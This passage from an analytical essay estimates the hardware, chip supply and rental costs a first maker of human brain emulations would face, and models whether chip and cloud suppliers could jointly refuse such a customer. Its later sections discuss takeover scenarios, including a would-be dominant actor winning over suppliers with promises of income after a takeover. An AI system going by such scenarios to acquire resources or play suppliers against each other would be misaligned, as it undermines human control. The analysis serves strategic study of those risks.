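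The number of SpiNNaker2 chips needed depends on memory, as it does for AI chips. An emulation with moderate pruning takes 2 petabytes, so it would need a million chips with 2 gigabytes each, or 2.5 million without pruning. A million chips would draw 2 to 5 megawatts, compared with about 17 for the 25,000 H100s that the same emulation needs. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the H100s would cost about $1,400 an hour, so even if the chips were free, the emulation would cost seven times as much as a professional paid $200 an hour. Electricity for the SpiNNaker2 machine would cost $160 to $400 an hour. The machine would probably need more than a million chips, because SpiNNaker2's capacity figures assume simple neurons.

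### How ordinary supercomputers compare

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of a real fruit fly's brain wiring on Intel's chips. But the largest brain models run on ordinary supercomputers. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, Japan's leading supercomputer. Each neuron had hundreds of compartments, compared with five in the memo's model. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, and the synapses did not change through learning.

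Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that a whole monkey brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. Running a brain at a useful speed is much harder than fitting it into a machine. The human brain has about 9,000 times as many neurons as the mouse model, so if each neuron needed the same computing power, it would take 9,000 Fugakus to run a human brain even 32 times slower than real time. If an emulation needs neurons this detailed, no machine in prospect, ordinary or special, would run it fast enough to do practical work.

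Much of the recent work on graphics chips uses simpler neurons. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the monkey's visual cortex about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics chips, and a random network of 230 million neurons on 1,024 newer ones. The team only extrapolated to a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons, on the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has about 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, though Futurism reported that they had demonstrated one. For networks spread over more than 1,024 chips, they had four chips build their own shares of the network, without building the rest or simulating any activity, and measured how much memory this took.

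The table sets these runs beside the capacities of the special machines, which are the most that each could hold.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Speed compared with a living brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (capacity) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 20 times faster |
| SpiNNaker2 in Dresden (capacity) | 5 billion | about 5 trillion | Same speed |
| 32 graphics chips, monkey visual cortex | 4 million | 24 billion | 15 times slower |
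| Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 times slower |
| 14,012 graphics chips, Fudan model | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 65 to 120 times slower |
| LineShine, CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported |

Unlike an emulation, CerebroSim and Izhikevich's program could regenerate synapses instead of storing them. CerebroSim could do this because its synapses were fixed and its wiring was partly random.

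Many groups have run the same circuit on different hardware, which allows a fairer comparison. The circuit represents the roughly 100,000 neurons and up to a billion synapses beneath a square millimetre of cortex. Senk and colleagues collected the results. In 2018, SpiNNaker's first version ran the circuit 20 times slower than real time. A year later, better software let the same type of chip run it in real time, using twice as many boards. By 2023, a single gaming graphics card ran it almost four times faster than real time. The fastest result came from a cluster of 35 FPGAs, chips that a buyer can reconfigure after purchase, which ran it 20 times faster than real time.

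The cluster was therefore about five times as fast as the graphics card, but it used only a third less energy per signal. Its chips were made on a much older process (28 nanometres against the graphics card's 5), so a special chip made on a modern process should have a much larger advantage. Senk and colleagues think a hundred times real time is plausible for dedicated designs, while even ten times looks difficult for ordinary processors without much better algorithms. These results are for a circuit that fits on one graphics card. A whole brain would be spread over thousands of chips, so communication would take up more of the time and a network designed for spikes should help more.

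On this evidence, the first maker could run its early emulations on ordinary hardware. Special chips might make each emulated worker several times cheaper, and they seem necessary for the high speeds in Shulman's scenario.

### How long a new chip takes

Customers can rent small amounts of special hardware as well as AI chips. heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud* reports that SpiNNaker2 is available this way. A team that wants its own chip must first design and check it, which commonly takes one to two years. This costs tens of millions of dollars on an older manufacturing process and can cost hundreds of millions on the newest. The team must then book time at a factory, which takes roughly three months to turn blank wafers into chips. Packaging and testing take another month or two, and a serious fault means changing the design and repeating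 the factory stage.

Going from a working chip to a large machine took about three or four years in two recent projects. Intel released the chip used in Hala Point in 2021 and delivered the machine in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. The SpiNNaker2 chip also dates from 2021, and its builders completed the Dresden machine in 2025. Both were research projects with modest budgets, so a first mover with billions of dollars could go faster.

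The first mover could also have special chips made in less advanced factories. GlobalFoundries makes SpiNNaker2 on a 22-nanometre process, according to eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*. The buyer therefore does not have to compete with AI companies for TSMC's best production lines. The first mover's emulated engineers could shorten the design stage and write the software, which made such a difference to SpiNNaker, but they could do little to shorten the months of manufacturing.

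### What happened with Bitcoin

Bitcoin mining is the best-known case of users abandoning ordinary processors for custom chips. Miners compete to find a number for which a fixed formula gives a rare result, and those who guess fastest win most of the new coins. When Bitcoin began in January 2009, people mined on ordinary processors, which made at most tens of millions of guesses per second. In 2010 they moved to graphics chips, which made hundreds of millions. Some switched to FPGAs in 2011, mainly to save electricity.

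The first custom chips for Bitcoin mining reached customers in early 2013. A machine from the Chinese company Avalon made about 66 billion guesses per second on roughly 600 watts. That was some 50 times as many guesses per unit of electricity as a good graphics card made, and graphics cards soon stopped being worth running.

Bitcoin mining took four years to move from ordinary computers to special chips, but for most of that time bitcoins were worth too little to pay for designing a chip. Small companies began raising money to design one in 2012, and the fastest had working chips within about a year. Those first chips were made with old manufacturing processes, and by the end of 2013 competitors using newer processes had made chips that were several times more efficient.

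Some makers of Bitcoin-mining machines sold them and others ran them. Avalon sold its machines, while ASICMiner, another Chinese company, mined with most of its early chips and sold machines later. The American company Butterfly Labs took customers' money in 2012 and delivered many of the machines about a year late, when they earned far less. A maker of emulation chips would have less choice. Anybody could download Bitcoin's software, but a chip company can't put emulations to work unless the first mover gives it a copy.

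A chip for brain emulation would probably take longer to develop than a Bitcoin mining chip and bring a smaller gain. Bitcoin's formula is short and fixed and needs almost no memory, and each chip can work alone, so engineers could design one small circuit and repeat it across the chip. An emulation needs petabytes of memory, and its chips have to exchange messages thousands of times a second. Even if development took only about a year, as it did for the fastest Bitcoin chips, it would use up the entire lead that Hanson expects.

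### If the first mover needed special chips

A need for special chips would remove most of the overhang, because hardly any exist. The first mover could not use data centres full of AI chips, however quickly it could rent them. Sparxity (formerly SpiNNcloud), which sells SpiNNaker2, says it has built 70,000 chips, according to *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026). Together they could hold 10.6 billion neurons, an eighth of a human brain, but they have only 7% of the memory that one pruned emulation needs.

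If special chips were better but not necessary, the first mover could start with a few expensive workers on ordinary hardware and order the chips at once. It would get its large, fast workforce a year or more later. By then its rivals might have emulations too, though they would also have to wait for chips unless they had ordered some in advance.

An order for a million chips with small cores and a lot of memory would be easier to recognise than an order for H100s, which would look like any AI company's. It would be for 14 times as many chips as Sparxity has made. The customer could still say the chips were for AI. Sparxity is itself moving into the AI market (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*), so large orders for such chips may one day be ordinary.

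A large stock of special chips built beforehand would reverse the argument, because it would itself be an overhang. A government could order one years before the neuroscience was finished. It would not need to know the final neuron model, because SpiNNaker2's cores are programmable and, as a co-founder says in The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*, the chip does not commit its users to spiking neurons. Whoever controlled the stock could scale up at once, while rivals with the same emulation but only AI chips would have slower and more expensive workers. With today's chips, however, running the 14,000 researchers needed to double the project's knowledge in six months would take 14 billion chips, 200,000 times as many as Sparxity has built. The stock would matter only if the chips had far more memory or the emulations needed far less.

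## How much hardware exists and how fast a buyer could get it

Because so few special chips exist, a first mover would have to start on AI chips, which are plentiful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were already installed and running if operators take three months to install a chip, and about 12 million if they take six.

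The total is rising quickly. Early in 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million. In November Epoch's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring sales to about 50 million by the end of 2026. The examples below use 20 million because Epoch's figures on who owns and uses the chips stop at the end of 2025.

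### Who has the chips

Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these were TPUs, which Google designs. Epoch AI calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. According to customs records in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

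OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of computing, rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain, especially for DeepMind, which might have used anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6 million, well under half of the chips in operation. Uses for the rest included choosing posts and advertisements for social media feeds, running freely downloadable models and serving smaller AI developers.

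If one emulation needs 20,000 H100s, OpenAI's whole supply would have run 87 of them.

### Why a count of H100-equivalents can mislead

Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI mostly estimates sales by dividing the companies' revenue by estimated prices, then checks the result against whatever the companies have disclosed. Most of its estimated ranges span a factor of about two. Epoch converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s.

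Epoch's practice of counting chips in H100 equivalents is sensible for AI but works poorly for emulations, because it measures matrix circuits that emulations can't use and ignores memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100 but has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Google's TPU v6e counts as 0.93 of an H100 but has 32 gigabytes. A moderately pruned emulation, which takes 2 petabytes, would fit on about 21,000 H20s or 62,500 TPU v6es. Epoch would count those H20s as about 3,100 H100s and the TPUs as about 58,000.

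These differences largely cancel out across the whole stock. Multiplying Epoch AI's sales figures for each model by that model's memory gives about 1.9 exabytes (1,900 petabytes) for the first 18 million H100-equivalents, so 20 million would have slightly more than 2 exabytes. That is enough for about 1,000 emulations with moderate pruning or 400 without any. Dividing 20 million by the 2026 memo's figure of 20,000 chips per emulation also gives 1,000.

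Memory speed would not lower this number. Together, all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can read about 70 million terabytes per second from memory, according to Epoch AI. If scattered data cut this to between 10% and 30% of that rate, as the memo expects, 1,000 pruned emulations could run at roughly one to three and a half times human speed. The total memory speed of the world's chips has also been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.3 for arithmetic speed, because chatbots need fast memory too.

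### How many workers the stock could run

An emulation can work longer hours than an employee. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so an emulation that never stopped would do the work of 4.4 employees. A faithful copy of a brain may still need sleep. If it slept eight hours a night and worked the rest of the time, it would do the work of 2.9 employees. The owner could avoid the sleep by restarting a rested copy for each task, as Shulman suggested, but that copy would not know what the previous one had learned.

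| H100s per emulation | Emulations on 20 million H100s | Employees working the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (the 2026 memo) | 1,000 | 2,900 to 4,400 |
| 100 (same hourly cost as a $200 professional) | 200,000 | 580,000 to 880,000 |
| 2 | 10 million | 29 to 44 million |

Long hours make the workforce larger without making it cheaper, since the owner pays for computing by the hour.

Shulman's "many millions" of emulations in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* would have to be very small. If 10 million of them shared all the world's AI chips, each would get only two H100s, with about 200 gigabytes of memory, which would fit only distilled networks. A government that took control of half of the American chips, about 7 million H100-equivalents, could run 360 emulations at the memo's estimate of about 20,000 chips each, or 72,000 at 100 chips each.

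AI Impacts did a similar calculation some years ago in *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?* It divided the world's computing hardware, then at least 200 exaflops (2 × 10²⁰ operations per second), by published estimates of the brain's computing power. The median estimate, 10¹⁸ operations per second, gives 200 brains. The lowest gives almost 7 million, and the highest gives less than one.

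The stock of hardware will be much larger by the time anybody emulates a human brain. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch doubts that it can keep growing at its recent pace unless AI transforms the economy. The stock would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by about 30% a year. If that continued, and $1 trillion bought 30 million H100-equivalents this year, ten years of spending at that level would buy 1.3 billion. That would be enough for 64,000 emulations of the kind the memo describes, provided that memory improved as fast as arithmetic.

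### Renting at short notice

A commenter on LessWrong's rerun of *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* thought Shulman had worried too much about where the hardware would come from, because the owner of an emulation could use services such as Amazon's cloud to buy as much computing as it could afford, at a fixed price, at any time.

This is true for small customers, but it was not true for large ones in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 Nvidia told investors that "the clouds are sold out" and that even its older chips were fully in use, according to a transcript from AlphaStreet. Nvidia has an interest in describing demand as strong, but prices rose too. Epoch found that by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a graphics chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April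 that the largest American data-centre companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not meet demand.

Most large users contract for computing years ahead. Anthropic, for example, committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). A newcomer would therefore have to bid for the small part of the stock that nobody has reserved, or pay someone to give up a reservation.

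How much the price would rise depends on how easily other users give way. Suppose the supply is fixed and the newcomer wants a fraction f of it. If a 1% rise in price makes the other users cut their use by about ε%, the price has to rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)^(1/ε)

With ε at 1, taking a tenth of the supply raises the price by 11%, and taking half doubles it. With ε at 0.5, the same purchases raise it by 23% and quadruple it. If contracts tie up 90% of the world's stock, a buyer who wants 5% of the total needs half of what is left and has to pay two to four times the usual price. A first mover could afford that if its emulations earned far more than AI does on the same chips. But an emulation that needs 20,000 H100s loses money even at the usual price.

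An emulation of that size also needs free chips in one data centre or in a few close together, though the links between distant brain regions could perhaps be longer. At human speed its processors have to finish a step together every 100 microseconds, and light travels only about 20 kilometres through optical fibre in that time. An emulation that ran on only 100 chips would fit into two of Nvidia's current racks, which hold 72 chips each, so its owner could rent a few racks at a time wherever they were free.

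Large blocks of computing sometimes become available. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 could hold 15 emulations. If the entire payment were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, nearly three times the memo's $2. The true price is lower because the deal also covers part of the successor, though Epoch suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium.

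### Waiting for new chips

A buyer who can't rent existing chips has to wait for new ones. Making an advanced AI chip takes a processor, stacks of fast memory, and a packaging process that joins the two on one base. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. Making more processors would have added few finished chips, because little memory or packaging capacity was left.

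Suppliers have expanded quickly. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. The market for fast memory nearly doubled in 2025 to $35 billion, but demand grew faster and prices jumped in early 2026. This shortage would affect emulations especially, because they need so much memory. Their makers might avoid it by using ordinary memory, which seems fast enough for emulations, but that would require a different chip.

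Factories make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about eight weeks before that shipment. Installation then takes a few weeks to three months. So even a customer at the front of the queue waits five to seven months for a working machine, and a first mover with a six-month lead would lose most or all of it waiting.

Even large customers can wait about a year or more for new chips. In December 2025 Broadcom, which develops custom AI chips for other companies, said a new customer had ordered $1 billion worth for delivery in late 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Meta's first order for a gigawatt of Broadcom's chips, part of a plan announced in April 2026, will start to arrive in the second half of 2027. Under another agreement from that month, Anthropic will get a further five gigawatts from 2027. Both dates come from MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call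 Transcript*. Once production is under way, output can rise faster than these dates suggest. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, though those chips already had buyers.

The machines also need electricity. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By OpenAI's figures, a data centre needs about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other overheads. An emulation running on 20,000 H100s would therefore need 22 megawatts, and a thousand such emulations would need 22 gigawatts. For comparison, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a plan to provide OpenAI and Anthropic with more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. A first mover could most easily get that much power by taking over data centres that already have it.

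### How fast AI companies have grown

OpenAI and Anthropic show how fast rich and determined buyers have added computing capacity. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster than its power supply because newer chips do more with the same power. Capacity rose about 17-fold in those two years, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, doubling about every six months.

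OpenAI added about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2025, enough for five or six more emulations a month. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, which works out at about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, so it grew this fast without paying much more than the ordinary price.

Anthropic has lately grown faster. It spent about $3 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2026, about $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. The extra $7 billion a quarter would pay for 1.1 to 1.6 million more H100-equivalents at $2 to $3 an hour each, enough to run 55 to 80 emulations, though some of the money may have gone to higher prices and other infrastructure. Anthropic could pay because its revenue was also growing, from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter alone.

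Both companies had advantages that a first mover might lack. They had worked with the big cloud companies for years, had signed many of their contracts well in advance, and had investors who could see that the product sold. Nvidia, Microsoft and others also invested in the companies buying from them. Both companies had room to grow because most of the world's AI computing was still in other hands, and Epoch expects that room to shrink within a few years.

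A first mover that matched OpenAI's pace would double its hardware once during a six-month lead. If it started with 1,000 workers, it would have 2,000 when its rivals arrived, or more if better software let it run more workers on the same hardware.

### What $1 billion and $100 billion would buy

Suppose the first maker of brain emulations tried to rent chips in late 2026. At $2 an hour, an H100 costs about $1,460 a month, so $1 billion would rent 685,000 of them for a month, enough for 34 emulations. The buyer would be very unlikely to find that many. If another Colossus 1 became available, $1 billion would rent it for a month at H100 rates of up to $4.60 an hour, enough for 15 emulations. Otherwise, the buyer might find 50,000 chips, enough for two emulations.

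At $2 an hour each, $1 billion would rent about 28,000 H100s for two years. Building the same capacity would cost at least as much. CRN reports that Broadcom's partners raised $35 billion for a one-gigawatt installation for Anthropic. At OpenAI's ratio of computing to electrical power, that comes to nearly $40,000 per H100-equivalent, so $1 billion would buy about 25,000. Either way, the first mover would have enough hardware for one emulation.

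A buyer with $100 billion could in theory rent 68 million H100s for a month, which is more than exist. The number it could actually get depends on how many other users would give up, and nobody has ever tried to buy on that scale in a month. If about 40 million were in operation, 5% would be 2 million, more than Anthropic seems to have added in six months. Two million therefore looks like a generous upper estimate, and the capacity of a single data centre the size of Colossus 1 looks like a cautious lower estimate. Over two years, supply would not be a major problem, since $100 billion is a small part of what the industry will spend. However, the money would cover only about 3 million chips over that period.

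| Budget and period | H100-equivalents | Emulations at 20,000 each | Emulations at 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, one month | 50,000 to 300,000 | 2 to 15 | 500 to 3,000 |
| $1 billion, two years | 25,000 to 28,000 | 1 | 250 to 280 |
| $100 billion, one month | 300,000 to 2 million | 15 to 100 | 3,000 to 20,000 |
| $100 billion, two years | About 3 million | 150 | 30,000 |

The monthly figures are rough guesses and would change with the market. After a slump in AI, the owners of half-empty data centres would welcome a new tenant, and a buyer with $1 billion might be able to rent several hundred thousand chips within weeks.

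In the earlier example with λ at 1, the first mover needed 14,000 researchers working normal hours to double its knowledge within six months. About 3,200 emulations working around the clock could do the same. At 20,000 H100s each, they would need 64 million, more than the industry has sold. Running them at three times human speed would cut this to 21 million, still far more than $100 billion could buy. At 100 H100s each, the 3,200 emulations would need 320,000, slightly more than Colossus 1 has, at a cost of about $2.8 billion for the six months. A first mover with emulations that efficient could rent the hardware from a single company, even in a market as tight as that of 2026.

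## Whether suppliers could agree to refuse a customer

That company could also refuse to supply the first mover, but a refusal stops a buyer only when no other seller is left. The number of sellers the first mover can try varies greatly along the supply chain.

### How many sellers each stage has

The most advanced chips require machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, a technology that ASML's *Our products* describes as "unique to ASML". Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of advanced chipmaking. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including older processes, at 75% in the third quarter of 2026.

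Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the market shares of the three makers of fast memory for the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The cloud figures are from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) and cover all rented computing, including ordinary websites and storage.

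| Stage | Main sellers | Time before a refusal slows the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML 100% | More than a year |
| Advanced chip factories | TSMC about 90% | 5 to 7 months |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 3 to 5 months |
| AI chip design | Nvidia over 66%; Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 1 to 3 months |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4%, Alibaba 4% | None |

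The times are approximate. Each is the time from a given stage to the finished chip, plus the few weeks to three months that installation takes.

A first mover that ordered special chips could avoid the two stages with the fewest suppliers, which are extreme ultraviolet machines and fast memory. A 22-nanometre process like SpiNNaker2's doesn't need those machines, and SMIC, UMC and GlobalFoundries, which together have about 12% of contract chipmaking, all offer processes of roughly that kind. Special chips could also use ordinary memory, which has more sellers than fast memory. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the whole memory market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026.

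### One closed stage is enough

A new machine needs something from every stage, so one closed stage stops it. But a stage closes only if every firm in it refuses. Suppose a chain has three stages, with one, three and five firms, and each firm refuses with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stage closes is

1 − (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/32) ≈ 58%

Most of this chance comes from the stage with a single firm. Without that stage, the chance would be 15%, and the five-firm stage closes only 3% of the time. Counting TSMC as a second single-firm stage raises the total to 79%.

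Firms would not decide independently, because they read the same news. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some event alarms them all, and that each firm has a 90% chance of refusing if alarmed and a 10% chance if not. Each firm still refuses half the time. The chance that some stage closes hardly changes, at 54%, but the chance that all five firms in the largest stage, cloud computing, refuse rises from 3% to 30%. A public scare would therefore matter most among the cloud companies, which are otherwise the least likely to act together and are the only ones that can act immediately.

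The calculation also overstates how easily suppliers at the early stages could refuse a customer. ASML is several sales removed from the first mover, so to refuse that one customer, it would have to make every firm in between promise to refuse as well. Or it could stop supplying TSMC, but that would deprive everyone who buys advanced chips. Even then, the machines already in TSMC's factories would keep working for as long as they had parts and maintenance.

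A refusal by chipmakers also would not affect chips already in use. Epoch AI reports that the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the chips in use when a refusal began would still be 62% of the stock six months later, but only 15% after two years. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could therefore do rather little to hold back a first mover that needed only months to scale up, though they could do a lot if it needed years.

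### How many owners of existing chips would have to refuse

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the stock, by Epoch AI's count. If all five refused a customer, the other owners would still have 5.8 million H100-equivalents.

Whether that is enough depends on how many chips each emulation needs. In the earlier example with λ at 1, the first mover needed about 3,200 emulations working around the clock to double its knowledge in six months. If it could rent every chip in the world, each emulation could use up to 6,250 H100s. Without the chips held by the five largest owners, the limit would be about 1,800. If it could rent only a tenth of the chips in either case, the limits would be 625 and 180.

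A joint refusal by the five would change the result only if the hardware needed per emulation fell within a fairly narrow range. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100s, the first mover could not run 3,200 of them even without a refusal. If each needed 100, the first mover would need only 1.6% of the stock, and nearly every large owner in the world would have to refuse it to stop it. Removing 71% of the stock would cancel out about 15 months of growth in the stock.

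The first mover might be one of the five. A refusal by cloud companies would have little effect on Google, which designs its own chips. Only TSMC, the memory makers and ASML could slow it.

### Why firms break such agreements

The economist George Stigler's "A Theory of Oligopoly" (1964) treats an agreement among sellers as a problem of policing. The sellers all gain if they all keep prices high, but each can gain more by secretly undercutting the rest. They can't see one another's deals, so they look for indirect signs of cheating, mainly customers who leave for no obvious reason. Agreements hold better when there are few sellers. They often hold against small buyers and fail against large ones, because a seller can easily give one big customer a secret discount but can't give one to thousands of small customers without its rivals hearing of it.

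A refusal to supply a first mover concerns exactly one big customer. It also removes the usual sign of cheating, which is lost sales, because the firms have all agreed to sell this customer nothing. They would have to detect the machines instead, which is possible if each emulation draws 22 megawatts and much harder if it fits into two racks. Intermediaries make cheating even harder to detect. Although American law bans the sale of advanced chips to China, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is twice what the 3,200 small emulations would need.

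Later economists turned the policing problem into a condition for keeping an agreement. Let C be what a supplier earns each year while it keeps to the agreement and D what it earns in the year it cheats. From the next year on, the other suppliers know and retaliate, perhaps with a price war, and it earns only P. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. Keeping to the agreement pays if

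C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δ · P/(1 − δ)

which is the same as

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

Each memory maker would gain little at first by breaking the agreement. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from memory between 2026 and 2028, an average of roughly $190 billion a year each. If the first mover spends $50 billion a year on computing and a third of that goes on memory, a firm that secretly took the whole order, and kept all of it as profit, would raise its income by about 9%. With C at 10, D at 11 and P at 8, the agreement holds if a dollar next year is worth at least 33 cents today, and most companies value it at around 90 cents. With δ at 0.9, cheating would leave a firm worse off on average if the chance of discovery is above about 6%.

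The condition assumes that the other firms will still be able to retaliate next year. A takeover could remove that possibility. Let v be the chance that the customer wins because the supplier helped it, and W the yearly income that the winner then allows the supplier. Keeping to the agreement now pays only if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δ/(1 − δ) · [(1 − v) · P + v · W]

With the same numbers, keeping to the agreement is worth 100. The table gives the value of breaking it.

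| The supplier's income after a takeover | No chance of takeover | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83 | 76 | 47 |
| The same as before | 83 | 85 | 92 |
| Three times as much | 83 | 103 | 182 |

A supplier that believed a promise of triple income would break the agreement to refuse the customer once it put the chance of a takeover above about 9%. A supplier that expected to lose everything would never break the agreement, and would have more reason to refuse if the customer looked stronger.

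The supplier therefore has to judge what the promise is worth, because neither it nor the first mover's lenders could enforce payment after a takeover. The winner might still treat a chipmaker well while it needed chips, but its large workforce of emulated engineers could learn to run the factories, so the need might not last. Payment in advance would be more persuasive than promises, but a first mover short of cash could not offer much.

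Fear of domination makes joint refusal easier than an ordinary cartel in this respect, but it adds another problem. If one memory maker sells, the others can no longer prevent the takeover by refusing, and would only lose the order and perhaps offend the winner. So a frightened supplier would refuse if it expected the others to refuse, but sell if it expected one of them to sell. If a supplier thought each of its two competitors was 90% likely to refuse, it would put the chance of both refusing at 81%. With four competitors, the chance would be 66%. Public commitments would help, since firms that want to refuse mainly need to be sure that the others will too.

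The customer would not share the suppliers' difficulty in acting together. In his 2008 reply to Hanson, Shulman imagined millions of copies with the same aims buying much of the existing hardware in several countries and making deals with individuals and governments. Even if the copies were less united than he expected, they would be negotiating for one owner, who could approach each supplier separately and tell each that another was about to sell.

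### How earlier agreements fared

Between about 1998 and 2002, the main makers of computer memory secretly coordinated the prices they charged large computer companies. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States and paid fines totaling $731 million. Micron escaped a fine by cooperating with investigators. The European Commission fined the producers €331 million in 2010 and again spared Micron, which had reported the cartel.

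The same three companies now make the fast memory for AI chips, so this case is an unusually close comparison. They coordinated for several years without a public agreement. But each of them made money by raising prices, and memory prices still collapsed in 2001 while the cartel was running. One member eventually reported the others to protect itself. Refusing a customer would bring the companies no extra income, and the customer could offer an informer much more than immunity from a fine.

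In the oil embargo of 1973, Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States, the Netherlands and some other countries, and also cut their total output. The oil companies responded by sending Arab oil to countries that the embargo did not cover and oil from elsewhere to those it did, so the embargoed countries suffered about as much as other importers. The damage came from the cut in output, which nearly quadrupled the price for everyone even though Iraq refused to take part in it. The Arab states ended the embargo on the United States in March 1974 without obtaining the Israeli withdrawal they had demanded.

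Chips would be as easy to redirect as oil. If Nvidia refused to sell to a first mover, an AI company could buy Nvidia's new chips and pass its old ones on to the first mover. Cloud companies are in a stronger position than oil producers were, because they can forbid customers from subletting their machines.

Cloud companies have refused customers, with mixed results. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Google and Apple removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. The three companies announced their decisions separately, within about two days. Parler went offline immediately but returned about five weeks later with a smaller host. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.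 *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data elsewhere and planned to use Amazon.

Parler's case resembles the calculation in which one event alarms every firm. It suggests several large companies can refuse a customer within days if the reason is public and dramatic. But both customers needed little hardware compared with an emulation project. A first mover that needed 300,000 H100s in one place would have far fewer smaller hosts to turn to. Even five weeks offline might use up a fifth of a six-month lead.

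### What suppliers have done in the AI shortage

Since 2025, suppliers have had more orders than they could fill, and have mostly responded by raising prices. S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected SK Hynix's average price for ordinary memory to rise 265% in 2026. A shortage also lets sellers choose their customers. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers.

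Suppliers have also rationed their output. TSMC plans to package 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but Nvidia has secured about half of the year's output, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*. ASML's *Strategic report* shows that it had orders worth €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, about 14 months of sales. In such a market, a supplier that distrusted a new customer could offer it a delivery date two years away and would not need to explain why. If other suppliers were equally short of capacity, they would give similar answers without any agreement.

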